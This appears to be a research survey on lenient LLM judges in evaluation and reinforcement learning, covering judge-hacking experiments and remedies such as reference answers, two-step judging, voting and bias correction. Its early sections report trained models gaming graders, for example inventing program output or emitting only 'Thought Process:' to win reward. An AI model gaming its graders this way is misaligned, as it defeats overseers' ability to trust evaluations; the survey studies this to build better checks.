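Random grading mistakes do limited harm because they don't consistently favor any one kind of wrong answer. Suppose a judge passes 96% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and each pass gives a reward of 1. If chance decides which wrong answers pass, every wrong answer gets 0.30 on average, which is 0.66 less than a right answer gets. Now suppose the judge passes every answer that ends with a confident check of the arithmetic, and 30% of wrong answers happen to end this way. The judge's error rates look the same, but a wrong answer with that ending now gets a reward of 1. A right answer can't get more than that, so a model that learns the ending has nothing further to gain from being right.

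In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes of both kinds in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random mistakes mostly just slowed learning. Consistent wrongful fails also mostly just slowed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese.

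Training suffered lasting damage when the checker consistently passed certain kinds of wrong answers. When it also accepted answers close to the right one, it was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and progress stalled. In other runs, the checker passed any answer containing a certain word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy stopped at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. The model could open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to include "python" it wrote a program it could not run and invented the output.

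The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by rejecting those on one side of the right answer. The checker then made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final results were worse, probably because the models learned to aim too high or too low. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train with if the wrong answers it accepts share a feature that the model can reproduce.

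### Training against real judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models exploit the mistakes of real LLM judges. Two small Qwen models were trained on grade-school mathematics using grades from judges that had each solution but no reference answer. The table shows results on 200 new problems, before and after 150 training steps.

| Source of reward | Model in training | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
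|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Qwen 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | Qwen 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| Answer key | Qwen 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

A developer who used the 3B judge for both training and testing would have reported an improvement from 57% to 91% while the model got worse. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. One was correct until the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

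The answer-key runs help separate the judge's effect from the limits of the training. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 points with the answer key, so the judge's mistakes probably explain why it gained nothing from the judge. The 0.5B model showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its flat result under the 7B judge is weak evidence about that judge's effect. The drops in its score under the weaker judges are much stronger evidence of those judges' effect.

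J also changed during training. Wang set a pass mark at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. At that mark, the 1.5B judge accepted 45% of the 0.5B model's wrong answers at the start of training and 99% later. If it still accepted 80% of the correct ones, J fell from 0.35 to −0.19, meaning the judge had begun to reward wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong before training were fooled less badly, though Wang could not rule out that the gap in ability between judge and model also mattered.

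Other results depend on whether the model finds a grading mistake it can exploit. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that was easily fooled by phrases that often introduce reasoning. After training with this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, incomplete software tests passed some wrong programs and inflated the training reward, but accuracy on new tasks did not suffer. The survey also cites a comparison in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The best judge in *OSReward* was 89.7% accurate over all runs, which falls between these figures, although the thresholds may differ for computer use. Models can also learn to fool judges that reason at length.

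Most of this evidence comes from small models and mathematics. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

### What a model learns from a lenient judge

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined which of a judge's mistakes affect answers to new questions. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

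Under these rules, a lenient judge rewards guessing. An answer with probability s of being right earns s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR) on average, the same formula as for a pass rate. With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, even an answer certain to be wrong earns 0.75 on average, so the model should never admit that it doesn't know. This fits Yue and Vance's results. One judge, at its most lenient setting, accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, and models trained with it learned to answer everything. A Llama model trained this way gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key.

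Mistakes about individual answers hardly spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the model had memorised the particular wrong answers that earned a reward.

Mistakes about a whole kind of question did spread to new questions of that kind. At a strict pass mark, one judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The Llama model then refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had previously got right. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand in a similar experiment. Refusals rose from 5% when all 12 were accepted to 90% when all 12 were rejected.

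That example involves severity, but a preference for a style of answer spread in the same way. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Leniency towards confident or polished work could therefore affect a model's answers far beyond the examples a judge marks, while passing scattered wrong answers might do little more than encourage guessing.

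### When judges label data for later judges

A lenient judge could also pass its standards on to other judges. A developer trains a new judge on its labels, and the new judge labels the next set of work. If each new judge perfectly reproduced the labels it was trained on, leniency would persist without growing. Suppose instead that each one makes random mistakes, accepting 96% of the work its predecessor would accept and 20% of the work its predecessor would reject.

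| Judge | Wrong work accepted | J | P<sub>+</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Second | 35% | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Third | 47% | 0.44 | 0.83 |

J is multiplied by 0.76 each time, so the judges become less able to tell good work from bad. They pass more wrong work but also fail more good work, so P<sub>+</sub> stays the same. Real judges could do better, since training on many examples averages out random mistakes in the labels, but they could also do worse if they exaggerate consistent mistakes. The Llama models in Yue and Vance's experiment refused most of the former-state capitals that their own judges would have accepted.

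Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Sun and colleagues filtered their training labels by agreement between judges because a single judge would have passed on its own bias. The judge they trained on these labels was much less lenient than the model they started from. Its TNR rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while its TPR fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. Training on model-made labels therefore doesn't always make the next judge more lenient, but filtering by agreement cannot remove mistakes that all the judges share.

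Model-made labels can also become the standard for testing judges. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a code-quality benchmark in which engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 items. A model had labelled the other 39, after being tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. If that model was slightly too lenient, an equally lenient judge would look more accurate than a stricter and better one.

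In the closest experiments to a complete loop, a model grades itself. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which a model earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Within about 260 steps, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48, while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance also rewarded models for agreeing with their own majority answers, but they took the votes before training and never updated them. On new questions, those models did about as well on average as models trained with the answer key. This suggests that self-grading is more dangerous when the grader changes along with the model, though the two experiments also differed in their tasks and training methods. Neither trained a separate judge on a lenient judge's labels, so they don't show whether leniency would grow from one judge to the next.

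## Remedies that leave the judge's weights unchanged

Developers can change a judge's input, how it reasons, which scale it uses, and how they combine or correct its verdicts without training it further. Many of these changes make a judge harsher, but not necessarily better. For example, a judge might accept 96% of correct work (its TPR) and reject 25% of wrong work (its TNR). Turning a random fifth of its passes into fails would raise its TNR to 40% but lower its TPR to 77%. J (TPR + TNR − 1), which measures how well the judge tells correct work from wrong work, would fall from 0.21 to 0.17.

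### Reference answers and source documents

The simplest remedy is to give the judge a correct answer to compare the work with. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They measured how much each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the prompt contained a reference answer. They found that judges can be too generous without one, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites the study as evidence that such judges give wrong answers too much credit. One reason may be that the judges don't know the answer themselves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, reports that judges without a reference agree with experts only on questions they can answer.

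*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared judges of different sizes and prices on exam answers. Scores rose and the judges disagreed more when they had no marking scheme. With a scheme, small judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and nearly all the benefit came from the scheme's official answer. On German law exams, however, *SoK* found that a marking scheme improved GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did, and that both together improved it most. A sample solution shows only one line of argument, while a legal problem often allows several good ones.

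Judges cannot find some errors without seeing the source material. In one example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved were not enough to answer the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The same judge caught the error once it could read the passages.

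On a benchmark of similar factual claims, access to the source raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 57–59% to 78–80%. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

A reference answer could not replace the source when many answers were acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct reference summary of a news article instead of the article itself, balanced accuracy was 55.2%, slightly lower than when the judges had neither. Giving judges the article increased their precision (the share of their complaints that were justified), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judges probably mistook harmless differences between two good summaries for errors. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer.

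Even on trivia questions, a list of accepted answers can be incomplete, and a judge that relies on it will then reject correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* had people check 384 answers against the facts. On answers the original dataset had marked wrong, judges with only the references had a balanced error (100% minus balanced accuracy) of 32 to 35%, while a grader that also used facts retrieved from Wikipedia had 16%. On answers the dataset had marked correct, a simple pass-or-fail judge with the references had a lower error than the Wikipedia grader, 19% compared with 24%. A reference therefore tends to raise TNR, but it can lower TPR if it leaves out acceptable answers.

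### Criteria and strict instructions

Detailed instructions can make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 10 recent models judge 600 answers to very difficult questions, always with the correct answer in the prompt. Under a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' mistakes were wrong answers marked correct. Under a long prompt with detailed rules, a reasoning procedure and worked examples, the share was 52.4%.

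The long prompt made the judges stricter, but accuracy stayed at about 96.5%, so wrongful fails must have risen as wrongful passes fell. If 3.5% of verdicts were wrong under both prompts, wrongful passes fell from 2.8% to 1.8% of all verdicts, and wrongful fails rose from 0.7% to 1.7%. The long prompt may still be worth using if wrongful passes do more harm than wrongful fails, and it worked for nine of the ten models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was by far the most lenient. Under every prompt, at least 96.6% of its mistakes were wrongful passes, perhaps because another Gemini model had written the answers.

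These accuracy figures may be too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, and treated the majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the combinations agreed on an answer. Their test therefore could not detect leniency that nearly all the judges shared.

Some developers tell the judge to be harsh. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton asked GPT-OSS 120B to rate four models' explanations of 400 sentiment labels on nine criteria. The prompt already asked for very critical evaluations, but most ratings were close to the maximum of 5. Adding three lines that told the judge to be a harsh but fair evaluator lowered the average ratings by 0.15 to 0.25 points and spread them out more. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a tough-evaluator prompt for conference papers, its scores also fell but became less spread out.

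Overton's judge became harsher on some models and criteria than on others. Its coherence ratings for explanations by GPT-OSS itself fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while those for another model, Command A, fell only from 4.89 to 4.50. Relevance ratings stayed at almost exactly 5 for every model. Overton had no correct ratings to compare these with, so the experiment can't show whether the lower ratings reflected real faults.

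Clear requirements can also keep a judge from finding false errors in good work. When Kumar and colleagues varied four inputs to a judge, the source document accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors. A statement of the requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. For verdicts, the source should therefore mainly help TNR, and the requirements TPR.

Developers can also derive the criteria from agent runs whose outcomes they already know. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) present one such method, RubricForge, in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. A judge marks a set of runs using draft criteria, and a model rewrites the criteria based on the judge's mistakes. After several rounds, the developer keeps the criteria under which the judge's marks best match the known outcomes of a separate set of runs,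 and uses them without further changes.

On customer-service tasks, a 7-billion-parameter judge wrongly passed 11.5% of failed runs with these criteria, compared with 17.3% using a general-purpose prompt. That is a third fewer, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The difference came from three runs, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.25). No verdict changed for the worse, so the gain in TNR did not reduce TPR.

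Quinn and colleagues argue that developers should worry mainly about wrongful passes, because a wrongful fail only leads to a retry. But a wrongful fail can do more harm if an AI system revises its work in response to the judge's complaints, because unfounded criticism can make good answers worse. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a system's answers initially met 84% of the stated constraints. After the system revised them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task, they met only 70%. When the system was asked to revise without feedback, its revised answers met 87%.

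### Describing success before judging

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested whether better prompts or more computation could eliminate leniency, which they call "agreement bias". They collected about 1,300 runs by agents on websites and desktop computers, and tested judges from more than 13 model families with at least 28 prompt templates. The judges saw the agents' screenshots and actions but not their written commentary, so persuasive commentary can't explain the leniency. On average across the templates, judges called about 70% of the runs successful, while the benchmark's checking programs passed 57%.

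The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose has two steps:

1. The judge sees the task and the opening screenshot, but not what the agent did. It describes what a successful run should involve.
2. The same judge then sees the whole run together with its own description, and gives a verdict.

Suppose the task is to buy the cheapest phone case, and the agent searches for phone cases and buys the first one listed. A judge that sees the run straight away may find a way to justify the purchase. If the judge has already written that the agent should sort the results by price, it can check whether the agent did. The table compares this method with the alternatives, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

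| Method | TPR, websites | TNR, websites | TPR, desktop | TNR, desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without reasoning | 91% | 44% | 97% | 60% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90% | 47% | 97% | 63% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several attempts | 92% | 48% | 97% | 62% |
| Criteria written for the benchmark | 83% | 53% | – | – |
| Extended reasoning | 90% | 55% | 95% | 73% |
| Describing success first | 84% | 71% | 92% | 81% |
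| Describing success first, with extended reasoning | 86% | 70% | 91% | 86% |

Compared with step-by-step reasoning, the benchmark's own criteria made the judge stricter but no better, raising TNR by 6 points and lowering TPR by 7. Extended reasoning improved the judge, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that more reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency. Their judges were given the correct answer and so had less to work out. Describing success first helped more than extended reasoning did. On websites, it raised TNR by 24 points over step-by-step reasoning and lowered TPR by 6.

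The method raised J for all 14 combinations of model and settings that Andrade and colleagues report, so it did more than move the pass mark. GPT-4.1 Mini gained the most. Its TNR rose from 40% to 65% and its accuracy rose by 14 points, while its TPR fell from 96% to 92%. Even GPT-5, the strongest judge in the comparison, improved its TNR from 78% to 87% and lost only one point of TPR. Its P<sub>+</sub> fell from 0.61 to 0.46, so it no longer leaned towards passing.

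Some of the lost TPR may not be a real loss. The checking programs count the phone-case run as a success if the first case happens to be the cheapest, even though the agent never compared prices. A judge that marks such a run as a failure disagrees with the program but arguably applies the better standard.

Andrade and colleagues also had judges supervise agents and tell them to try again when something seemed wrong. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

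| Task | Agent alone | With an ordinary judge | With a judge that describes success first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| Desktop | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot assembling a stand and hanging a tool on it | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The ordinary judge barely helped the computer-using agents because it so often approved their mistakes. It made the robot better at getting halfway through the task but worse at finishing it. The two-step judge wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of the website tasks, but the agent still succeeded on nearly all of those, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. The agent and two-step judge together used 2.2 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the agent and ordinary judge.

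In another experiment, agents reflected on the judge's verdict and attempted the same tasks again. After three rounds, the two-step judge raised the success rate by up to 10.4 points, while progress with the ordinary judge soon stalled. A perfect checker raised it by up to 21 points, so the two-step judge achieved about half of the possible gain. Many of the remaining mistakes came from misread screenshots.

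These results weaken the explanation that lenient judges simply lack the ability to find errors. The judge's weights did not change, so they must already have encoded much of what success required, but the judge did not apply it when it evaluated the run. Andrade and colleagues suggest that pretraining and RLHF may both contribute to leniency, but they did not test either.

### Changing the scale

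Adding a verdict between success and failure can help a judge catch more failures. When Andrade and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash choose only between success and failure, its TNR on websites was 36%. Adding "partial success", which they counted as a failure, gave the judge a label for doubtful runs and raised TNR to 47%, while TPR stayed at 90%. The effect was small on desktop tasks, where TNR rose from 61% to 63% and TPR fell from 99% to 97%.

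Numerical scales have a separate problem, which is that a judge's scores can bunch around one value. Sato and colleagues found that aligned models often gave scores around 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. Two of the three remedies they tried were raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more random, and reweighting the scores to match the distribution of human ones. If a judge gives an 8 to 60% of translations and people give it to 20%, reweighting multiplies the judge's probability of an 8 by 20/60, or one third, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

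The third remedy, changing the range of scores in the prompt, worked best. It reduced bunching and in some cases brought the scores closer to human ones. But Sato and colleagues found no rule for choosing the range, so a developer has to try several and compare the results with human marks. The range can also bias the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges overrated the toxicity of sentences on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the range.

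A model may also have favourite numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure them by asking the model for random numbers within the range of the scale. An unbiased model would pick each number equally often. They then correct the probability of each score y:

corrected P(y) ∝ P(y) × [U / P<sub>random</sub>(y)]<sup>λ</sup>

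Here U is the equal share that each number should get, P<sub>random</sub>(y) is how often the model picks y as its random number, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model picks 4 as its random number 40% of the time and 2 only 10% of the time. When it grades an essay, it considers a 4 three times as likely as a 2. A full correction (λ = 1) divides those odds by four, which makes 2 slightly more likely than 4. With λ = 0.5, the correction divides them by two, and 4 remains more likely.

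The researchers tested five open models on four tasks. One version of the method included the task's instructions in the request for random numbers. This version raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for judgments of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Most of the second gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose by only about 0.02. This version barely improved ratings of how helpful a chatbot's answers were, and an older correction did better on them.

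These numerical corrections don't directly target leniency. They can lower or raise a judge's scores, depending on which numbers the judge is biased towards. The studies report agreement with human scores, not TPR and TNR. A developer who uses a corrected score to pass or fail work still has to choose a pass mark and measure both rates.

### Votes and vetoes

Majority voting works if most judges are right about most pieces of work. When each judge catches only a quarter of the wrong work, the majority usually passes it. Suppose 14 judges each have a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, and their mistakes are independent. If seven objections are enough to reject, they reject a wrong piece of work only 3.8% of the time, compared with 25% for a single judge. If four objections are enough, they reject it 48% of the time and still pass almost all the correct work.

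Real judges share many of their mistakes. The table compares this calculation with the results of Jain and colleagues, whose 14 judges assessed feedback on student programs.

| Objections needed to reject | TPR, independent mistakes | TNR, independent mistakes | TPR, actual judges | TNR, actual judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (majority rule) | almost 100% | 4% | – | 19.2% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 48% | 95.5% | 30.9% |
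| 1 | 56% | 98% | at least 58% | 71–74% |

The last row's actual figures follow from how often the judges were unanimous. The 14 judges unanimously accepted about 58% of the valid feedback and more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, and no voting rule can catch an error that every judge misses. Even when four objections were needed to reject feedback, P<sub>+</sub> was about 0.94, so the panel was almost as lenient in its mistakes as a typical single judge.

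Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four because it gave the best estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid. The largest error in those estimates was 2.8 percentage points, against 4.8 for the majority rule. They needed human labels to find the best threshold, and another task or panel might need a different one. Unreadable verdicts from judges raised the majority rule's largest error to 14.8 points but hardly affected the veto.

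Other studies also found that voting does little to correct shared mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that it helped little when judging computer-use runs, where most of the judges lean towards passing. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median verdict of three LLM judges on several datasets. The median never beat the most accurate single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points less accurate. However, the best judge was chosen after the results were known, which favours that judge. When another kind of grading model made mistakes on health questions, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice as often as expected if the mistakes were independent.

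Combining judges helps more when their biases differ. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged three models' ratings of the sentiment or toxicity of sentences, and the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35 to 37%. The models' errors partly cancelled out because some rated too high and others too low, which would not happen on a panel where every judge is lenient.

### Correcting a success rate

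If a developer only needs to know how often a system succeeds, the judge does not have to improve. The developer can measure its TPR and TNR on work that people have labelled and solve the pass-rate formula for the true success rate:

true success rate = [measured pass rate − (1 − TNR)] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With a TPR of 96%, a TNR of 25% and a measured pass rate of 87.6%, the corrected pass rate is (0.876 − 0.75) / 0.21, or 60%. But dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the measured rate by almost five. With 1,000 tasks, the measured rate has a margin of error of about ±2 points, and the corrected rate has a margin of almost ±10 points, even if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly.

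In practice the developer has to estimate those error rates as well. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m<sub>0</sub> + s² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m<sub>1</sub>] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

where p is the measured pass rate on n tasks, s is the corrected success rate, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of wrong and correct answers with human labels. With 100 of each, the margin of error in the example grows to about ±22 points. A developer could do much better by ignoring the judge. Human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers would give the success rate to within about ±7 points.

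With a better judge, whose rates were both 90%, the corrected margin would be about ±6.5 points, roughly the same as with the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of several current judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels. To get more from a fixed number of labels, they suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then labelling more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty.

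The correction still works if the new system succeeds more or less often than the systems in the labelled set, but it fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose the new system's mistakes are harder to spot, and the judge catches only 20% of them instead of 25%. The measured pass rate becomes 89.6%, and the formula corrects this to 69.5%, but the true rate is 60%. Lee and colleagues propose estimating the error rates separately for different groups of answers, such as short and long ones. This helps only if the developer knows which features affect the judge's error rates.

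Jain and colleagues extend the correction to many judges at once. With 14 judges and 14 writers, they had 196 pass rates. The pass-rate formula should reproduce all of them from 42 unknowns, which are each model's true success rate as a writer and its TPR and TNR as a judge. They search for the values that fit best, with a penalty for departing from what human labels show about some of the models. The penalty weights errors in TNR ten times as heavily as errors in TPR.

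The method needs the human labels. Without them, it was off by as much as 15.8 points, because high pass rates could equally be due to generous judges or excellent feedback. With labels for one writer's feedback, it was about as accurate as the best vote. With labels for five writers, Jain and colleagues report a maximum error of 1.2 percentage points.

That figure is less impressive than it looks because only six writers had human labels. After using five, the researchers had one left to test on, so the "maximum" is the error for that one writer, averaged over the six possible choices. The six true rates were also similar, with five between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing each writer's rate as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average, and the method about halved that error. Like the simpler correction, the method assumes that each judge has the same TPR and TNR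 for every writer.

These corrections adjust the average but don't change any individual verdict. A developer who learns that the true success rate is 60% rather than 87.6% still doesn't know which of the accepted answers are wrong, so can't remove them from a training set. The corrections don't help with GRPO training either. Applying the same formula to every reward shifts and stretches them all equally, and GRPO cancels this out because it normalizes each reward within its group.

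## Training models to be evaluators

Developers can also train a judge further on the task of grading, which makes it a post-trained evaluator. This training has made very lenient judges roughly even-handed. Most of the change seems to come from a stricter pass mark, and there is much less evidence that the judges got better at telling good work from bad.

### The usual recipe

The training usually has three steps:

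1. The developer collects pieces of work and a correct grade for each one. The grades may come from people, from checking programs or from stronger judges.
2. The developer fine-tunes a model on written judgments, in which some reasoning about the work leads to a verdict. The model learns to predict the text of these judgments, much as it learned to predict good answers in instruction tuning.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several judgments of the same work. A judgment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the grade and 0 if it doesn't, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct verdicts.

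*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the third step the dominant way to train LLM judges. That step needs only grades, so developers can use data without written reasoning. But one number for a whole judgment gives the model little guidance about which criteria to apply. This hardly matters in mathematics, where correctness is the obvious criterion. With a story or advice, though, a judge can reach the right verdict for a poor reason and still earn the full reward. Judges that Hong and colleagues trained on annotators' written reasons instead did 2 to 9 percentage points better on the subjective kinds of question they tested.

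This training method does not reward judgments for being pleasant to read. If the labels are grades for single pieces of work, a judge that avoids bad grades loses reward whenever the correct grade is bad. But the labels are often comparisons, so this penalty may not apply.

### Comparisons and pass/fail labels

Suppose a judge has an internal rating s(y) for each answer y, and picks answer A over answer B with probability

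P(A) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

As with reward models, an amount added to every rating cancels out when ratings are compared. A judge that would pass everything can therefore earn the same reward as one that would pass nothing, so the training doesn't favor a lenient or a strict pass mark. The pass mark may still drift, because the same weights produce both the choices between answers and the pass-or-fail verdicts, but the labels don't determine the direction.

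Pass/fail labels do act on the pass mark. Let the judge pass an answer with probability σ(s(y) − t), where t is the pass mark. Raising t slightly costs reward on correct work and gains it on wrong work, and the total reward changes at the rate

(sum of w over wrong work) − (sum of w over correct work)

where w = σ(s − t) × [1 − σ(s − t)]. This weight is largest for work right at the pass mark and close to zero for work that the judge is sure about. Training therefore makes the judge stricter for as long as the doubtful cases contain more wrong work than correct work, and more generous if they contain less.

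So a developer can make a judge stricter just by adding more deceptive failures to the training set. Another way is to make wrongful passes more expensive. If a judge believes that an answer is correct with probability p, and a wrongful pass costs an extra k points of reward, it earns more by passing the answer only when

p > (1 + k) / (2 + k)

With no extra cost the threshold is one half, and with k = 1 it is two thirds.

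### OS-Shepherd

Sun and colleagues trained their two judges of computer-using agents, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B (9 and 35 billion parameters), on pass/fail labels. They first fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on their corpus of about 97,000 judgments of 70,000 runs, filtered by agreement between strong judges. Each example included a strong judge's reasoning, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The fine-tuned models still struggled with false successes, in which an agent fails but its record looks like a completed task. For the reinforcement learning stage, the team therefore collected about 3,100 runs, most of them false successes that the 9B model misjudged in its default answer but got right in some repeated attempts. This suits GRPO, the training method they used, because if all eight judgments of a run are wrong, there is no correct judgment to reinforce. The team also included some ordinary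 successes to keep the models from becoming too ready to reject runs.

The reward was 1 for a correct verdict in the required format, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in that format, and 0 for a badly formatted answer. The table compares the two models before any of this training and after both stages. P<sub>+</sub>, calculated from the published rates, is above 0.5 for a lenient judge and below 0.5 for a severe one.

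| Model | Runs | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | P<sub>+</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | All | 98.9% → 86.6% | 59.9% → 86.0% | 79.4% → 86.3% | 0.97 → 0.51 |
| 9B | Hard | 97.7% → 66.3% | 14.1% → 57.6% | 55.9% → 61.9% | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| 35B | All | 92.4% → 85.0% | 74.5% → 86.2% | 83.5% → 85.6% | 0.77 → 0.48 |
| 35B | Hard | 83.7% → 68.6% | 36.9% → 60.1% | 60.3% → 64.3% | 0.79 → 0.56 |

The training removed nearly all of the leniency. On the hard runs, the 9B model caught 114 of the 198 failures, up from 28, but it also rejected 29 of the 86 successes, up from 2, so its balanced accuracy rose by only 6 points. Its plain accuracy on those runs was 60.2%, still below the 70% that a judge would get by rejecting every run.

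### A stricter pass mark or better discrimination?

Balanced accuracy rose for both models, which could mean that they became better at telling successes from failures, that they put their pass marks in a better place, or both. A judge with good ratings still has low balanced accuracy if its pass mark is in the wrong place, and it scores 50% if it passes everything.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments made under uncertainty, offers a way to separate the two. Suppose that the judge's internal ratings of good runs form one bell curve and its ratings of bad runs form another of the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

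separation = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the curve below it. Moving the pass mark changes TPR and TNR but not the separation. The best balanced accuracy comes from a pass mark halfway between the two centres. The table shows what the untrained models could have achieved on this assumption if someone had only moved their pass marks.

| Model | Runs | Separation before | Separation after | Untrained model with the best pass mark | Trained model |
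|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | All | 2.54 | 2.19 | 90% | 86.3% |
| 9B | Hard | 0.92 | 0.61 | 68% | 61.9% |
| 35B | All | 2.09 | 2.13 | 85% | 85.6% |
| 35B | Hard | 0.65 | 0.74 | 63% | 64.3% |

By this estimate, a better pass mark alone would have given the 35B model about four fifths of its improvement on all runs and three fifths on the hard ones. The 9B model appears to have become worse at telling successful runs from failed ones, but that result depends on very few errors, because the untrained model rejected only 2 successful hard runs and about 5 successful runs overall. The estimate also assumes that ratings form bell curves, but real ratings may not. To check directly, a developer could take the probability that the untrained model gives to the verdict "success", raise the pass mark on it until the model's TPR matched the trained model's, and then compare their TNRs.

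Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that the reinforcement learning stage changed where the 9B model errs but not how often, and they credit fine-tuning with most of the gain in accuracy. The calculation above suggests that fine-tuning may also have worked largely by moving the pass mark.

A better pass mark is still worth having. On the hard runs, the average reward advantage of a success over a failure (J) doubled from 0.12 to 0.24 with the 9B model as the judge. According to the formula that Rad and colleagues derived, an agent in training would learn only about a quarter faster, because GRPO rescales rewards and so already makes up for some of the difference. Price also matters, since the 51,200 judgments in a modest training run would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B and about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

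### Transfer to other benchmarks

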